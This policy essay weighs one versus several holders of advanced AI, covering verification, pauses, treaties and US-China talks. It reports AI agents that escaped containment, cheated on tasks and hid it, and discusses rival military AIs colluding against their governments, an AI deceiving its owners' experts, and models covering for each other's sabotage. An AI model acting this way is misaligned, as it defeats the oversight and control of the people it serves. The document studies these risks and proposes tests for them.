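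Daley's first lesson matches Vaynman and Volpe's warning that inspectors would have to see a country's secrets. An inspector checking the size of a training run, for example, could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a war. Daley wants monitoring systems that pass on only what the agreement requires and let the inspected country confirm what the systems recorded.

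His second lesson is that better technology may not help. AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run in a mass of data will also be good at working out a laboratory's plans from the same data. A country also has to consider what future systems might extract from records its rival keeps today.

The third problem is that politicians, not engineers, decide how much doubt is acceptable. A country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by detonating it in a large enough cavern. Opponents of a complete test ban treated this as proof that nobody could verify one, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be to do. Opponents of an AI agreement can always imagine another hidden data centre. Daley thinks the three problems make one another worse, because fear of spying leads countries to restrict access, restricted access leaves more doubt, and doubt leads critics to demand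 more access.

The agreement he describes would go out of date as algorithms improved, as would a fixed ceiling on chips. Some models also get better when they spend longer on each answer, which requires no new training run that a developer would have to declare. Monitoring would have to be fast enough to reveal a violation before the developer had trained and copied the model.

Daley's bargain appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that believed it was months from decisive control would have little reason to let its rival monitor it. Governments are therefore least likely to accept monitoring when a bid for control is under way, which is a strong reason to set it up early, while they still doubt that anyone can win outright.

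### A trial that both governments could run

Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments adopted their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks that is too slow for AI. He recommends short, repeated exercises that test what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it leaks. These could begin before any treaty, as national or unofficial projects.

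The most convincing exercise would set one team to hide forbidden work and another to find it. The first team would split its work among several data centres, mix it with ordinary business and use the most efficient methods available. In some rounds it would hide nothing, to test whether the second team raised false alarms. If the second team caught 95 per cent of violations early enough to act and wrongly accused only 1 per cent of innocent projects, about five in six alarms would be real in the earlier example of 1,000 reports, compared with fewer than one in three with moderate proof.

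Some rounds would have to test whether the second team could detect automated research as well as large training runs. The first team might gradually hand its work over to AI, with a few people still approving the results, while the second tried to judge when this had gone too far. If the second team could not, Abecassis would be right that states need an earlier red line, no matter how good they were at finding large data centres.

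Neither government could rehearse an attack on the other's projects, but a developer could test how well it would survive one. It could shut down its largest data centre without warning its researchers and time how long they took to get back to full speed elsewhere. If they recovered within days, sabotage would be little more than a nuisance. If recovery took most of a year, the developer could lose its lead, and the threat of sabotage would be serious. Companies already have a reason to run this test, since fires and floods can also close a data centre, but they would be reluctant to publish results showing how easily rivals could stop them.

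## Whether several holders would be safer than one

If rivals could detect and stop every bid for decisive control, several governments and companies would have advanced AI, each strong enough to resist the others. People could still lose control over their own lives or die in large numbers.

### Competition without a winner

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which companies buy software to advise their managers, and soon let it replace the managers because companies that do so earn more. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and people understand less and less of what the companies do. Production keeps growing until it uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Nobody plans this, and it makes little difference which company automates first, because any company that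 refuses loses business to the others.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Citizens have often used their influence over one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for laws that restrain employers, but AI could weaken their influence over all these institutions at about the same time.

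Even a modest gain in speed from removing human approval could leave a country that keeps people in charge far behind its rivals. Suppose a country's economy grows 30 per cent a year if people approve every major decision and 40 per cent if they don't. If two countries started equal and only one kept its human approvers, its economy would be half the size of the other's after a little over nine years, and it might then be afraid to keep them.

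Sceptics can reply that companies compete hard and still obey safety and labour laws, because the same laws apply to their competitors. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, they could also warn the owners where the competition was heading and help them negotiate a way out. This is a good reply for companies within one country, but countries have no government above them to make rules for them.

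Caution can be expensive even within one country. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for a slowdown, and AI stocks fell that week, Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The investors gave both companies a reason not to slow down, even though they weren't trying to take power from anyone.

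A single holder would face less of this pressure because it would have no rival to keep up with. But a government with an AI workforce and no rivals would need its citizens just as little, so the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen there too.

### Rival AI systems that cooperate

Cotra compares future armies to police officers who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Once some armies run on AI, the others will need AI to defend themselves, until every military depends on it completely. She fears that American and Chinese military AI could then cooperate against both governments. The two systems could do this even with different goals, as long as each expected to do better through a deal than under human supervision. If they did, the balance of power between the two countries would protect nobody, because neither government would control its own forces.

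AI agents have already worked together against their developer's wishes. Martin describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face organised themselves to escape a contained environment, cheat on their tasks and hide what they were doing. They all came from one developer, though, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems that rival countries have trained to fight each other.

A larger conspiracy is also more likely to be exposed. If each AI system had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a plot between two systems would have about a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and a plot among 50 would have a 92 per cent chance. Governments could raise the chance of exposure by using AI from different developers to check one another. By this reasoning, many holders would be safer than two. But if developers train their systems in similar ways, as Cotra expects, 50 systems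 that all reason alike might be no more likely to expose the plot than one.

### Attackers who get ahead of defenders

Having more holders also means more people who could misuse AI or let someone steal it. General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, said that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours, according to a mid-2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. If that is right, a hospital or a small country's electricity company would have little chance against a similar model.

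Biological weapons are a greater worry, because nobody can repair a human body as quickly as a program. Martin mentions an Anthropic report about users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude for research that could help someone build such weapons. Anthropic could not have noticed these attempts if the users had run a private copy of an open model.

But several actors could hold the most dangerous AI without everyone having it. Five governments could balance one another while keeping it from everybody else, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues want. Defenders can also do a lot with a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is reassuring that a determined company can repair so much, but less so that there were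 so many flaws to repair.

However, a small group of holders may not stay small. If the cost of building a given AI system fell by two-thirds every year, a $10 billion project would cost about $41 million after five years, which many more governments and some criminal groups could afford. A balance among a few powers could therefore allow time to build defences, but it would not remove the need for them.

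### A treaty against superintelligence

Nate Sharpe, a commenter on Cotra's essay, asked whether people could avoid these problems by never letting AI reach the level of human researchers. Supporters of agreed limits want something similar. Such limits would apply the same rule to everyone, including the country in the lead. A single holder, by contrast, would stop everyone else and keep going itself, and under a threat of sabotage, each country would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far.

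Miotti wants the strictest option, an international ban on developing superintelligence. He thinks no technical method for controlling AI far smarter than people is in sight. Even if one scientist found a method, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. In 2023 he helped write the proposal for MAGIC, which would have let only one international institution develop advanced AI. His ban has no such exception, so nobody would hold decisive control.

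He thinks governments could monitor a ban because so few companies can make the hardware developers need. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines TSMC uses, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one such centre in the United Arab Emirates. Each member country would enforce the ban at home. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

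Miotti points out that people were also pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons, so it is a poor precedent for a rule that binds the strongest actors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons for every member, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. A huge data centre is harder to hide than a biological laboratory, but Miotti expects that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

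A ban on superintelligence would be hardest to enforce against the United States or China. Sanctions from smaller countries might not stop either one, and if sanctions failed, the other countries would have to consider sabotage. The ban might therefore still depend on deterrence. But it would give the threat of sabotage a clearer basis, because a country that broke a rule it had agreed to could not claim that its rival had mistaken ordinary research for an attempt to build superintelligence.

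The ban has some unlikely supporters, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits, some of which fall short of a ban. Miotti admits that the US government has little interest in international cooperation.

### Slower progress under shared rules

A more moderate approach would let AI development continue at a speed that safety work can match. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had asked democracies to scale up quickly and gain military superiority.

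Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, with help from governments where necessary. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports his warning that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments complied.

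If the plan stopped at the second step, it would mostly slow American companies and narrow their lead over China. The United States could preserve that lead by tightening its chip controls at the same time, and Beijing suspects that this is the aim. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

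*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for an American law. According to Constantin, one would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Covering internal use matters because a company seeking control could keep its best model to itself, and a law limited to public releases would not apply to that model.

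OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, 30 November, rejects a race in which one company emerges as the sole winner. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and these limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

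The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For example, if the probabilities for four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

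Perplexity is easy to measure, but companies can compare their scores only if they all use the same hidden text and count words the same way. It also doesn't measure the improvements that come from giving a finished model new tools or more time to think. Language models already predict text better than people do, so human performance wouldn't provide a natural limit. OpenAI wants to use other tests as well, and any agreement would probably depend heavily on them.

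OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits or whether they would apply to a government's own projects. Amodei would start with outside evaluators and then ask Congress for a law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, since Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Limits designed by the leading companies could also be easier for them to meet than for smaller competitors.

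### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Some companies have slowed down unilaterally. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards.

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin writes that no incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its security and alignment work isn't ready. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and will move over 100 more.

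Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. If a rival's research were running ten times faster than today, the rival would make about 14 months' worth of progress at today's pace in those six weeks, so a company that paused during an intelligence recursion would lose far more ground than one that paused before it.

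Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research to improve future ones. If it trained such a model every 12 weeks, the newest one would be unavailable for this research a sixth of the time, rising to half if AI shortened the interval to four weeks. The rule would also limit Anthropic to about 26 generations a year, because each would have to wait two weeks before helping to build the next. A waiting period therefore becomes stricter as research speeds up, as a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement should.

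The companies have not published figures that would let outsiders check how much the pauses hurt them, and both have a reason to emphasise the harm while asking for rules that would bind their competitors. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without an agreement, but not that it could stop for long or that others would follow. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind said self-improvement had produced a leap in its Gemini models.

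In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic hopes to lead other companies towards better standards by competing with them, but he points out that competing also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

Some kinds of pause don't reduce the danger of decisive control. Musk expected research to continue and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Withholding a model protects the public from criminals but also widens the gap between what the company has and what anyone else can use.

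### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI throughout 2026 and agreed on ways to communicate but not on any limits on what either may build.

| Meeting | What came of it | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks about guardrails | Everything, since nobody signed anything |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | How the channel would work |
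| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that people will take part in military decisions involving AI, and a promise of "joint guardrails" | What the guardrails are, when they would start and how anyone would check them |

*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) covers the May talks. Just before the September summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first formal AI dialogue since Trump returned to office (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House announced the incident channel on 25 September, and *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) describes the work on military communications.

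The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far. It would let the two governments discuss an accidental break-in, like the one in Australia, before either retaliated. But they were still settling the details when their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

The Shenzhen understanding rests largely on what the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports him as saying that Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi more generally, as wanting AI to remain under human control. The new understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But compliance would be hard to check,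 and an officer who approved a thousand AI recommendations an hour might satisfy the understanding without controlling anything. Either country could also build superintelligence without breaking it.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the next day without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reports that Washington had also just tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Trump may prefer a deal between two leaders to rules that bind every country, and such a deal could leave the rest of the world facing two holders instead of one.

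Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A promise to report large training runs to each other would be a bigger step than anything they agreed to in 2026, because it would cover AI development as well as accidents and military use.

### One project with several owners

A jointly controlled project is meant to avoid both a race and a single ruler. Several governments would run one laboratory, ban competing projects, and require several of them to approve any important use of its AI. One question is how many governments should have to agree.

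Suppose there are five owners. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse the AI, and the same chance of refusing to approve something the world urgently needs.

| Approvals required | Chance that abusers could act | Chance that refusals would block an urgent action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals keeps both dangers low. The owners could also use different rules for different decisions, such as four approvals to train a stronger model but only one or two to shut it down. A delay in training a model is usually easier to correct than a delay in stopping one.

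The calculation assumes that owners act independently and that everyone obeys the votes. If three of the five were close allies, they would effectively be one owner with a majority. The country where the data centre stood might seize it, and an AI that deceived one owner's experts could probably deceive the rest. Splitting the necessary parts among the owners would help protect against seizure. One country might host the chips while others held keys that the chips needed to run, as in Buterin's proposal for weekly permissions. The host would still have the chips and might eventually find a way around the keys.

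Such a project would prevent domination by one state if the safeguards held, but everyone outside it would still face a single holder. It therefore needs members who don't already agree with each other, even though they would make it slower and harder to start.

### Countries outside the race

Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but little chance of building the leading AI, have the most to gain from limits. They would give up less than the United States or China, and they would be subject to whoever won. Some also control things the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with lithography machines.

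An embargo works slowly, however. If a country replaces a fifth of its chips every year, losing access to all new chips would cut its stock by only 20 per cent in the first year. An embargo could prevent a large build-up of compute, but it would be too slow to stop an intelligence recursion that took a few months. Middle powers would have to use their leverage early, when the danger looked least certain and their own companies wanted the sales.

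Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports. If he does this, countries that hoped to gain influence by hosting American AI would have less to bargain with.

China's president, Xi Jinping, has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and a shared cloud platform, and has said that no single country should develop AI alone, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The models would give these countries an alternative to American companies, but if China controlled the cloud platform, they would depend on China instead. Middle powers would be a stronger counterweight if they pooled their own compute and bargained as a group. They could also supply inspectors whom both the United States and China might accept, since neither would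 trust the other's.

### Which mistakes people could undo

Every arrangement could turn out to be a mistake, so it matters who could correct it afterwards.

| Failure | If there is one holder | If there are several |
|---|---|---|
| A bad policy | Only the holder could change it | Other holders could try something better |
| A developer loses control of its AI | Probably permanent | Others might contain it, unless their AI joined in |
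| People gradually lose influence | The holder could reverse it without fearing a rival, if it wanted to | Holders could reverse it together, but with more difficulty each year |
| War or an engineered plague | Less likely between states | Survivors could rebuild, unless there were none |

A world with several holders could later choose to have one, but a single holder would have to give up its power voluntarily before there could be several again. This is a strong reason to start with several, but only if the world is likely to survive the period when several actors hold power.

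Suppose that giving one institution control today carries a 30 per cent chance of permanent disaster, and that ten more years of research and negotiation would cut that to 10 per cent. If a world with several holders faced a 1 per cent chance of permanent disaster each year, waiting and then giving one institution control would carry a total risk of about 19 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, the total would be about 34 per cent, making it more dangerous to wait than to act today. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about one holder or several may be disagreeing about how dangerous the next ten years would be.

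Governments can lift agreed limits if the danger proves exaggerated, so limits are the easiest mistake to reverse. But if limits delayed medical AI for long, people would die who could have been cured. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The mistake could also be permanent if one country secretly broke the limits and gained decisive control.

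### Evidence that would favour one holder or several

Researchers could test whether rival AI systems would cooperate against people by planting sabotage in the work of one company's model, asking another company's model to check it, and letting the two models communicate. If the checkers nearly always reported the sabotage, even when the other model offered them something in return for silence, several holders would look safer. If models from different companies often covered for each other, a balance between countries would offer much less protection.

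If a small group used a widely available model to make a weapon that only governments could make before, that would be strong evidence for fewer holders. If capable models spread for years without an increase in serious attacks on hospitals and power companies, that would be evidence for more holders. Signs that companies were removing human approval from important decisions, despite wanting to keep it, would support Critch's worry and strengthen the case for common rules.

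Agreed limits would look more realistic if a developer kept to a limit after falling behind. Anthropic has to decide in January whether to begin training its next models or wait longer. If a competitor had just released something much better and Anthropic still waited because its safety work wasn't finished, that would be stronger evidence of restraint than a pause by a company in the lead. The equivalent between governments would be the United States accepting a limit low enough to delay a project it had already planned, and letting Chinese inspectors check that it complied.
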